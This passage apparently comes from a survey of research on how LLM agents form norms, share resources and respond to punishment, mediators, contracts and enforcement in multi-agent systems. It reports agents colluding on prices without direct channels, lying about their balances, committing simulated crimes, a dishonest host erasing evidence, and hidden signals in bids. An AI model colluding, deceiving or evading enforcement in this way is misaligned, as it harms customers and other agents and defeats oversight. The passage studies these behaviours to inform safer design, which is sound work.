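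Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the letter the group had not chosen, to test how many it took to overturn a convention. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent of the group. For the language models, it ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. The 2 per cent figure comes from groups of 48, where one such agent was enough. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. An attacker who controlled one agent could therefore change some conventions, but would need about two-thirds of the group to change the most stable ones.

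Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual ending. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that every model they questioned described a game against one opponent, in which the best plan was to keep repeating whatever worked first. If the models had followed that plan, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Memorisation also doesn't easily explain how a stubborn minority could overturn a convention. The reply makes a convincing case that the models did not memorise which letter wins. They may still have learned from text to repeat a success, but this matters little to a designer who only wants the agents to agree.

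### Taking less than one could

Agents give nothing up when they agree on a letter, but sharing a limited resource is harder because each has to take less than it could. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested this in a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. Each can catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. The agents could talk between catches, yet 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse.

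Those models are now old, but newer ones have had similar trouble. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model manage households that shared an energy reserve. Each household needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night beyond what it could supply itself, so the group needed 11. The reserve refilled fastest when half full. The agents could not communicate or see what the others took. Their instructions were to keep their own electricity running for as long as possible, and included a warning that heavy use could reduce what the reserve supplied later.

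When the reserve could replace 11 kilowatt-hours or more per round, the agents preserved it. When it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs with low reasoning effort. The households could have prevented this by each saving about half a kilowatt-hour a night, under 5 per cent of their total night-time demand. More reasoning helped the Gemini model considerably but not the GPT or Grok models.

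Selfishness alone doesn't explain this outcome. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's electricity at 95 per cent of the previous round's, but would drain it at 90 per cent, much as the models did. The agents may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to anticipate each other, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

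A further problem is that contributors can get back less of what they put in as the group grows. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256. They had three small commercial models write strategies as computer programs, which then played against each other. The models were told to make half of the strategies selfish and half serve the group. In one game, each agent can keep a point or put it in a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If everyone contributes, each gets 2 points per round, and if nobody does, each gets 1. A contributor gets back half of its own point in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

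Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an instruction, compared results with another user, and tended to copy that user if they had done better. The table shows the group's total payoff after many rounds of copying, on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible total) to 100 per cent (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributing to a shared pot** | 65% | 4% |
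| **Preventing a disaster, if at least half contribute** | 57% | 23% |
| **Harvesting a resource that regrows** | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish agents. Cooperation did better in small groups, probably because some happened to contain only cooperative agents, which earned enough for other users to copy them. If half of all users have cooperative agents, one in 16 random groups of four will be fully cooperative, but practically no group of 64 will be.

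Two of the three models managed the regrowing resource well at every group size when all the agents had instructions to serve the group. These models could write strategies that limited how much agents took, but users had no incentive to keep requesting such strategies. The agents also couldn't communicate, build reputations or punish one another, so the results apply to settings without institutions and don't establish a limit on what LLM agents can do.

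### A town with laws and no police

Written rules might make up for the missing institutions even if nobody enforces them. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. Its first season ran five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade, vote on proposals and write new articles for the town's constitution. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and agents saw them in the constitution, in their prompts and in the descriptions of the tools whose use would break them. Agents could report crimes at the police station, but these reports had no effect, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which studies what happens when the rules are enforced.

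The crime figures, from Emergence AI's *Emergence World* web page, count punches, thefts and arson.

| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 0 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A mixture of all four** | 3 | 352 | 15 |

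All five towns had the same rules, so a designer who relies on unenforced rules is relying mostly on the model. The GPT-5-mini town also shows that a low crime rate isn't enough. Its agents hardly hurt each other, but they didn't do what they needed to survive, and they never cast a vote.

The Claude town was the most orderly, but its agents still broke some rules. Akkil and colleagues checked messages against account balances and confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none left while still holding some. No other town had as many confirmed deceptions. The agents also cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour, so they passed their many new laws with little debate. Their lack of violence may come more from training than from any norm that formed in the town.

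The mixed town offers some evidence that a group can influence its members. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Claude agents, which had committed no crimes among themselves, committed three in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. In their breakdown of the mixed town's crimes, two Gemini agents committed 91 per cent, so any restraining influence did not affect every agent. The breakdown totals 237 crimes, well below the 352 on the company's page.

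Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest could be a sign of growing restraint. A simpler explanation, based on the company's page, is that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and got broadly similar outcomes, but the detailed figures come from one run per town. Most of the models were also cheaper versions, which their makers' best models might outperform.

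### When sellers stop competing

Agents sometimes develop restraint on their own, but it may not be the kind their designer wants. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price of 10, and tried to maximise its own profit. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, competition should push the price down to just above 10. Given a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

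A high price can last when sellers respond to price cuts by cutting their own prices. If four sellers with a unit cost of 10 charge 14 and share 100 customers equally, each earns 25 × 4 = 100 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all the customers and earns 399, which is 299 more than before. If the others then cut their prices to 10, it earns nothing, and after three rounds without its usual 100 it has lost about as much as it gained. A public board lets every seller notice a price cut at once. The households in the energy experiment could see the reserve shrinking but not who was draining it, which may be one reason they showed less restraint.

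Visible prices help customers compare sellers, so a designer would not want to hide them. The market would instead need a rule against collusion and someone to enforce it, because the sellers all profit from colluding and have no reason to stop. Agents may not cooperate even when they can talk. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards.

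Unwanted coordination also happens outside such games. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real cases of agents working together without authorisation.

*Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah et al., 2025) argues that researchers who simulate societies should welcome unpredictable behaviour and let agents develop their own norms. This makes sense when the goal is to discover what could happen, but less so for a company that runs a market or a hospital and has to deal with the consequences of whatever norm develops.

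### Which norms can be left alone

A designer can leave a norm to form by itself when any shared choice will do and an occasional clash does little harm. Such a norm needs little enforcement, so a hospital could let its robots settle on which side of the corridor to use. But if the hospital controls all the robots, it can tell them to keep right with a single instruction and avoid the collisions they would have while learning. Letting a norm form by itself is more useful when the robots have different owners, or when the norm concerns something that didn't exist when the robots were built. Even then, the hospital should write the norm down once it has formed, so that a single new robot that doesn't adapt can't overturn it.

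The hospital shouldn't leave charger sharing to chance in the same way. Each robot gains by charging a little longer than its share, and most of the harm falls on the others. A few robots that meet every day and can see who is charging might learn to hold back, but the evidence gives little reason to expect this from 64 robots with different owners.

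## Does punishment change what language-model agents do?

A hospital could fine robots that stay too long at the charger, for example by taking away charging credits. Only experiments can show whether this would deter a robot that runs on a language model, and the results so far are mixed.

### Joining a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues tested this with a public goods game, in which agents pay into a shared pot, in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group. If all seven are in one group, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it pays in. It therefore ends the round with about 15 more tokens if it keeps all 20 than if it pays them all in.

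Before each round, every agent chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members each received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. If six members each spent one token to punish an agent that contributed nothing, that agent would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained by not contributing.

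| | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People, in an earlier experiment** | 93% by the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o** | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| **o1-preview** | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| **o1-mini** | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, and two of them often avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little. o1-mini's written reasoning included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. However, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions at the medium setting, and the o1-preview figures come from a single run.

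The most cooperative models hardly punished anyone. Llama gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, and GPT-4o almost never punished. The experiment therefore shows which models will join a group that can punish, but not whether an agent behaves better after being punished.

### Punishing the wrong agents

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested a similar game with and without punishment. Groups of four agents played ten rounds, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family. When people played this game, the option to punish raised the average contribution in the last round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With the models, it lowered contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

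Part of the explanation may be that three of the six model sizes punished agents more for contributing more, which gives agents a reason to contribute less. The agents don't seem to have been taking revenge, because the punishments they gave had almost no relation to those they had received in the previous round. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did target low contributors, but its contributions still fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.5 tokens.

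These are small models by current standards, and the parser counted any answer it couldn't interpret as no punishment. The agents also needed less correction than people did, since without punishment they still contributed between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round, when people had dropped to 3. But the largest model still had plenty of room to improve, and punishment didn't raise its contributions.

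### Where punishment seemed to help

In the best-known positive result, from *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), letting agents give up resources to punish others raised the scores of groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not of groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Twelve agents met in random pairs, and one of each pair could give up some of its resources so that the other received twice that amount. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. According to Anagnou and Salge, Claude agents punished sparingly, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

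Even the Claude result doesn't show that agents learn from penalties. Punishment makes an agent poorer, poor agents drop out, and newcomers copy those that remain. A group could become more cooperative this way even if no agent changed its behaviour after a penalty.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave a manager the power to punish and reward. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, and only the manager could see what each agent contributed. Agents running Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of cases without a manager and in 100 per cent with one. But the groups with a manager could also talk, and talking without a manager had raised the rate to 95 per cent.

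A fairer comparison comes from groups of five different models that could talk in both conditions. Without a manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, but hardly changed in the one mixture without Qwen Plus. This suggests that managers help when some agents persistently free-ride, although managers could also hand out rewards, so the effect may not come from punishment alone. The figures are also noisy. Gemini cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another whose conditions look the same.

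### How a mediator and a contract change the game

Instead of punishing agents after the event, a designer can change the choices they face. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways to do this. One of their games was a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 3 |
| **A defects** | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

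Each agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 2.

A mediator is a program that agents can ask to choose for them, under a rule that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
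| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too, so A needs to trust the mediator but not B.

A contract changes the payoffs through payments that the agents agree on beforehand. Suppose an agent that defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. The defector then keeps 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2.

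| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 1 |
| **A defects** | A 1, B 2 | A 1, B 1 |

Now each agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would be enough to deter defection, because without the payment an agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. This is the deterrence condition for a penalty that the agent is certain to pay.

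Tewolde and colleagues also tested repetition, in which the same agents keep playing each other, and reputation, in which partners change but each agent can see its new partner's record. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile without outside enforcement. Suppose there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, and both agents cooperate until one defects, after which both always defect. An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points. An agent that defects in the first round gets 3 points and expects 4 more from later rounds, for a total of 7.

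Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four methods can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and that reputations include enough history. But universal defection is also stable, so the proof doesn't predict what agents will do. The researchers therefore tested six models in four social dilemmas, telling each model to maximise its own points. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff if everyone defects, and 100 per cent the payoff if everyone cooperates.

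| Method | Equal mix of the six models | After users switch to models that score better |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation** | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Willis and colleagues found that in large groups without institutions, users who copied the best earners ended up with selfish agents. The right-hand column shows that with repetition, a mediator or a contract, the agents that cooperated earned the most instead.

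Reputation did worst of the four, and extending the record to cover the partner's earlier partners made it less effective. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so they weren't using the information as the theory assumes.

Agents most often cited their own payoff when explaining their choices. A language model instructed to maximise points can evidently take a payment into account if it reads the terms before acting and can't avoid paying. Fines in a hospital or a market would be less certain, and the agents there might have other goals.

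### Six ways to police a market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested some of the same methods in a busier setting. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent that accepted an offer could take the goods and send nothing back. After 50 rounds, scripted cheats began joining the market, reaching 16 by round 151. All the agents could talk freely throughout.

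The table gives the average honest agent's gain for six of the methods and for conversation alone.

| Added to free conversation | Rounds 1–50, before any cheats joined | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediator that carries out both sides of a trade** | 359 | 1,556 |
| **Freedom to drop trading partners, with public scores** | 339 | 1,352 |
| **Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions** | 318 | 1,288 |
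| **Nothing** | 318 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts with a penalty for breach** | 271 | 1,130 |
| **A court that charges a fee for each complaint** | 206 | 852 |
| **Sanctions that agents pay to impose** | 189 | 685 |

The mediator did best because neither side could cheat once both had delegated a trade to it, and using it was free. Contracts did much worse here than in the simple games. Each one needed a proposal, a review and a signature, and agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They also broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, despite the penalty.

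Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for sanctions to free-riding, since each agent would rather let others pay to punish cheats. Free-riding can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as the one with conversation alone. Instead, honest agents gained little more than half as much, and this shortfall existed before any cheats joined. Agents may have spent too much on punishing each other, with each unit spent destroying three of the target's, or having the option to punish may have made them more suspicious.

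Ng and Shen ran each method only once, with one model. A later test suggests how much results can vary between runs. When they replaced the scripted cheats with language models given simple instructions to do damage, honest agents gained 14 per cent *more*. The mediator's 15 per cent lead over the second-best method could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over the court and the paid sanctions is probably too large for chance to explain.

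### Refusing a crime or fining the criminal

The simulated town of Emergence World had laws but no enforcement. *Guardrails Between Agents* tested enforcement in 79 runs of a smaller version of the town. All ten agents ran on a Grok model, because Grok's town had been the most violent. In some runs, the software refused any call to the four tools for punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. In others, agents could commit these crimes, but a victim or witness could report them, and the software fined the offender if there was proof.

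The table shows the second of the four studies, with five runs of three simulated days for each condition. Anchor is one of the ten agents.

| | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **No enforcement** | 191 | 39 |
| **Fines, with proof from witnesses** | 267 | 18 |
| **Fines, with proof from a signed record of every action** | 260 | 9 |
| **Forbidden calls refused** | 0 | 0 |

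There were no crimes under refusal because the software made them impossible, so we learn little about the agents from that result. We learn more from their continued attempts to commit crimes, which the software refused 37 times. In the first study, some towns had a quota for each type of crime, and in one of them the agents used up their quota for intimidation and started punching people.

Crime totals were higher under fines, but this doesn't prove that fines cause crime. Runs with identical rules ranged from 2 crimes to 123, and fines were rare because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and seldom did.

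In the third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third of them. The signed record proved 92 per cent of those reports, compared with 42 per cent for witnesses. Anchor received 54 of the 57 fines and committed 86 per cent of the crimes. After a fine, offenders typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a drawback.

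The fines were also too small to deter an agent that cared only about influence. An act of intimidation, the most common crime, earned 80 points of influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. A third of crimes were reported, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points, less than the gain. The fine would have had to exceed about 240 points to deter such an agent. Anchor's behaviour is therefore what the classical theory would predict, and it isn't evidence that language models ignore penalties.

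The other nine agents may have responded to punishment. In the third study, they committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it came from the signed record. But their prompts also included a warning that the record would always prove a reported crime, and this warning may have mattered more than the fines.

### A host that cheats

In the first three studies, honest software applied the rules. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform. There were no crimes when this host was honest, but when the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, all by Anchor, and erased the evidence. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against its agents and all 55 false reports it filed against innocent agents.

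In the alternative design, the other organisations had to approve each action in a shared record before it took effect. The same cheating then led to no crimes and no false convictions. This result also matters for mediators, because agents that delegate their choices to a mediator depend on its honesty.

The victims did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host never upheld any. No agent proposed expelling a member of the host's organisation.

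The study has clear limits. It used one model, with only three to five runs per condition, and a single agent told to provoke conflict committed most of the crimes. Only one organisation cheated, so the study doesn't show what would happen if two colluded. The agents couldn't attack the protocol itself. Two of the three researchers designed that protocol, and all three designed the rule language it uses. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published all their data, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't replace an independent test.

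### Why a fine might not work

The simplest explanation for Anchor's persistence is that the fine was too small. An agent may also no longer have the fine in its memory when it next makes a decision. Its prompt may give it a goal that the fine doesn't affect, such as causing conflict. Or the fine may take something the agent has no stake in. Anagnou and Salge define an agent as having a stake in something, such as its influence points, if it acts differently when that thing is under threat.

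Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for Anchor, which usually offended again within an hour and mentioned the reports in its reasoning. The other explanations are harder to separate, because the same agent had an unusual goal and faced fines that were too small. An experiment could separate them by making one change at a time to the same town:

| Change | If crimes fall, the likely problem was |
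|---|---|
| **Show the agent its past fines before every decision** | Forgetting |
| **Replace the profile that asks for conflict** | A goal that fines don't affect |
| **Tell the agent to maximise the points that fines take away** | No stake in those points |
| **Raise the fine until the expected penalty exceeds the gain** | A fine that was too small |

The experiment should also combine the changes, because a larger fine won't deter an agent that doesn't care about the points. Anagnou and Salge point out that if harsher sanctions change only an agent's apologies, the sanctions aren't affecting anything it has a stake in. Another condition could fine agents at random, to check whether they respond to the link between crime and penalty or only to losing points. The experiment would need several models and more than one offender.

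If the problem turned out to be the goal in the prompt, fining the agent's owner would make more sense, because the owner can rewrite the prompt.

### What prevention cannot reach

Software can refuse a call to a punching tool because it can recognise the call, but it can't in general determine whether a permitted message is a lie. The agents in the town could still use permitted tools to insult each other, spread false stories or plot against a third agent, and the researchers didn't measure how often they did.

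In Ng and Shen's most damaging attack on the mediator, hostile agents sent messages that mentioned a real trade and added an accusation nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also made offers designed to waste honest agents' time. The mediator could guarantee the trades that agents brought to it, but it couldn't make them trust each other enough to propose one. In the 50 rounds after the hostile agents arrived, trades between honest agents were 28.5 per cent lower than with scripted cheats. The honest agents' total gain over the full run was 13.3 per cent lower, though a single run can vary by that much.

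Preventing bad actions also doesn't make agents take good ones. In the first study of the simulated town, one of the three towns with complete prevention collapsed without any crime when its agents ran out of energy. Across the study, some agents died with unspent credits they could have used to recharge.

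## Which approach suits which setting

Most applications have some rules that software can enforce, like the simulated town's ban on punching, and some that it can't, like a ban on lying. A designer can usually tell which rules are which before building anything. The right mix of protocols and conversation also depends on how fast and cheap each decision has to be, how much harm one failure does, and who owns the agents.

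### Checks to make before building

Explicit protocols work only where the designer can list the possible actions and terms in advance. To check, the designer can try to fit 200 past cases into a proposed form. Bookings for a hospital's loading dock would probably fit, since each has a date, a slot and a firm. Some deals in Anthropic's Project Deal, such as one for a day with a dog, would not. If 190 of the 200 cases fit, the designer can keep the form and send cases like the other ten to a language model or a person.

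Enforcement depends on whether a program can detect violations. The designer can test this by having two people mark the violations in the same logs separately. If they often disagree, a program is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. If they agree, the designer can write a check, run it on those logs, and count the violations it misses and the actions it flags wrongly. Prevention also requires the program to recognise an action before it takes effect, whereas a fine can be imposed later, once there is evidence. For a rule such as "be considerate to patients", the designer has to rely on instructions, training and people who review a sample of cases.

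Language models are too slow for some control tasks. A robot moving at 1.3 metres a second covers about two metres in the 1.5 seconds a short call to a language model might take. The model could set the robot's destination but shouldn't control its braking.

The cost of failure determines how much a safeguard is worth. A safeguard pays for itself if

share of decisions in which it prevents a failure × cost of a failure > cost of the safeguard per decision.

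If a check prevents one failure in 1,000 decisions and a failure costs $5, the check is worth at most half a cent per decision. If a failure costs $50,000, the check is worth up to $50 per decision, which would pay for a person to look at each case. This calculation uses averages, so it understates the value of preventing a loss the owner could not recover from.

### Offering one task to 1,000 agents

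Communication load is easiest to see in the contract net, where a manager announces a task and agents bid for it. If the manager has to address 1,000 agents separately and all of them bid, the task takes 1,000 announcements, 1,000 bids, one award and one final report, or 2,002 messages. In FIPA's version, the manager also sends a rejection to each of the 999 losing bidders, which brings the total to 3,001.

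The comparison below uses the 2,002 messages, and all its figures are illustrative. Ordinary code is assumed to take 50 microseconds per message on a processor that rents for 10 cents an hour. A model call is assumed to read 500 tokens, write 100 and take 1.5 seconds. Each call costs a tenth of a cent at the price Anthropic published for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, which was $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

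| | Structured data | One model call per message |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of one task** | About $0.000003 | About $2 |
| **Time for the manager to read the bids one by one** | 0.05 seconds | 25 minutes |
| **Cost of one task per second for a day** | About 24 cents | About $173,000 |

The manager could cut the 25 minutes to a few seconds by running its 1,000 calls at once, but the cost would stay the same. Even at a tenth of the price, running one task every second would cost more than $17,000 a day.

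Paying $2 for an LLM to choose a contractor may be reasonable when the job is refitting a hospital ward. To justify the cost, its choice must be worth at least $2 more, on average, than the one a program would make by price and date. The LLM is unlikely to add that much value when choosing who moves one parcel.

A designer can also use far fewer calls. If each bid is 100 tokens long, a model can read all 1,000 in a single call for about ten cents, though it may favour the bids it reads first, as models did in Microsoft's simulated marketplace. Alternatively, a model could write the announcement in one call and, after code ranks the bids, read the comments attached to the best five in another, for less than a cent in total. Classical designers also reduce the number of messages, for example through event-triggered communication, which Wang and colleagues describe as sending updates when the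 system's state requires them instead of at fixed intervals.

### When the agents have different owners

A company that owns all 1,000 agents can change this kind of design whenever it likes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the company owns only some of them. The report, which the Australian government funded and published in August, sorts deployments by the minimum governance that binds all the interacting agents.

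| Tier | Who can impose controls | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance** | One organisation, over every agent | All the agents come from the same organisation |
| **Federated governance** | Each organisation over its own agents, and a shared agreement or platform over what passes between them | The agreement or platform |
| **Open environment** | Each organisation over its own agents, with voluntary standards for the rest | Whatever an agent can verify, which may be nothing |

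Structured messages become less reliable when they pass between companies. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July, even though both agents have followed the format. The companies need to agree on units and date formats as well as field names, and on who decides if they still disagree.

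Mistakes are also harder to undo between companies than within one. A company can reverse a transfer between two of its own departments, but once its agent has made a binding commitment to another firm, undoing it requires that firm's cooperation or a legal process. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest human approval for irreversible or high-value transactions and cancellation periods in the agreement. Each company sees only its own logs, so neither can trace an error across both systems unless they have arranged to share records.

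Penalties such as dismissal or legal liability do not deter an agent, and its identity may last only minutes, so the shared framework has to link each agent to an accountable owner. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues favor quotas or prices that the framework enforces over voluntary restraint.

A designer can easily misjudge which tier applies. If a company builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends their own agent, the company is now dealing with software it doesn't control. It should repeat its checks when this starts to happen.

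The report usefully lists who can fix which problems, but it doesn't measure how well the fixes work. Many of its examples still have people on one side, such as Walmart's negotiating agents, which bargain with human suppliers. Its warnings about what happens when both sides use agents draw heavily on simulations and experience with human markets.

### Settings and approaches

The table applies these conditions to some typical settings.

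| Setting | Conditions that matter most | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots sharing lanes and doorways** | Few possible moves, very fast decisions, costly collisions | Planned paths, reservations and locks |
| **Rival firms bidding for licences** | Terms known in advance, high stakes, no trust | Explicit bids, published rules and penalties |
| **One company's agents doing research or programming** | Steps unknown in advance, mistakes mostly reversible | A language-model orchestrator, shared files, and tests or review |
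| **Customer refunds** | Varied conversations, but payments that a program can check | A model for the conversation and a check on each payment |
| **Buying from other people's agents** | Varied goods, real money, no trust | Conversation, verified identity, spending limits and the owner's approval |
| **Harmless habits among robots with different owners** | Any shared choice will do | A convention that forms by itself, which someone then writes down |
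| **Tact and consideration** | Violations that no program can reliably detect | Training, instructions and human review |

Real applications often contain several of these settings. The hospital might use reservations in its corridors and a language model at its information desk.

### Warehouse robots

Kiva Systems built one of the best-known robot fleets, in which hundreds of machines carry shelves to workers who pack orders. As the company's founders described the system in 2008, a central job manager assigns the work, and a separate software agent for each robot plans its path across a grid with a standard search algorithm. Patents that Kiva filed in 2006 add a reservation system, in which a robot requests the next stretch of its path and no other robot may enter that stretch until the first one releases it.

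The setting meets nearly every condition for an explicit protocol. A robot can do only a few things, a program can detect which squares are occupied, and one company controls the whole floor. Conversation would add delay but no useful information, since the robots only need to know each other's positions and destinations.

Reservations alone don't guarantee that the robots keep moving. If four robots occupy a block of four squares and each is waiting for the square in front of it, they can't collide, but they can't move either. To prevent this, the planner needs another rule, such as one-way lanes with a gap in every loop.

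Amazon, which bought Kiva in 2012, said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. It also introduced DeepFleet, a model that learns from the robots' movements and predicts traffic rather than text, and expected it to make their travel 10 per cent more efficient. Such a model works well with reservations, because a bad prediction may cause a queue but the reservations still prevent crashes.

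### Spectrum auctions

Spectrum auctions need explicit rules because the bidders are rivals and billions of dollars are at stake. Speed matters little, since each round can last long enough for a person to think. In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought airwaves from television stations and sold them to mobile operators. It raised $19.8 billion and paid about $10 billion of this to 175 stations.

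In the buying half, the FCC offered each station a price that fell each round. A station could accept the new price or leave the auction and stay on the air. Before each cut, software checked whether it could still find the station a channel without interference, given the stations that had already left. If it couldn't, the price stopped falling and the FCC bought the station's airwaves.

Suppose three stations compete for one remaining channel, and their licences are worth $10 million, $20 million and $30 million to their owners. All three receive the same offer for their licences, which starts at $50 million and falls. When it drops below $30 million, the $30 million station leaves the auction and takes the channel. The software can't fit the other two on a channel, so each sells for about $30 million. Neither would have gained by bluffing and leaving early, since the $20 million station,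 for example, would have kept a licence worth $20 million instead of receiving $30 million.

Kevin Leyton-Brown, Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, who helped design the auction, explained in 2017 that it had to be simple for bidders and solvable by computer. A station only had to compare a price with its own valuation, while the software handled more than two million restrictions on which stations could use which channels.

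Bidders can signal to each other through the amounts they bid. In an American auction in the 1990s, US West was competing with a smaller firm, McLeod, for licence number 378. Most bids were in round thousands, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences elsewhere that McLeod had been about to win. McLeod understood the signal and stopped competing for number 378. The FCC later had bidders choose from a list of amounts, so they could no longer hide messages in the final digits. An auction open to language-model agents would need the same precaution, and a free-text field would make such signals much harder to stop.

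### Research and programming teams

The opposite conditions apply inside a company that uses agents for research or programming. Nobody can list in advance the steps needed to answer an open question, so Anthropic's research system lets a lead agent make the plan. In programming, the company can test the result and return to an earlier version if it fails. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual in this respect. Lawyers, for example, have to read an agent's advice to know whether it is sound, so a legal team made of agents would need more human review.

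Reid and colleagues spoke with firms in several industries and concluded that companies rarely connected agents on purpose in mid-2026. The main exception was programming, where an orchestrator creates worker agents for parts of a job. Customer service systems more often pass the whole conversation from one agent to another, so only one is active at a time. The sample was small, but it suggests that long discussions among agents were much less common in business than in research papers.

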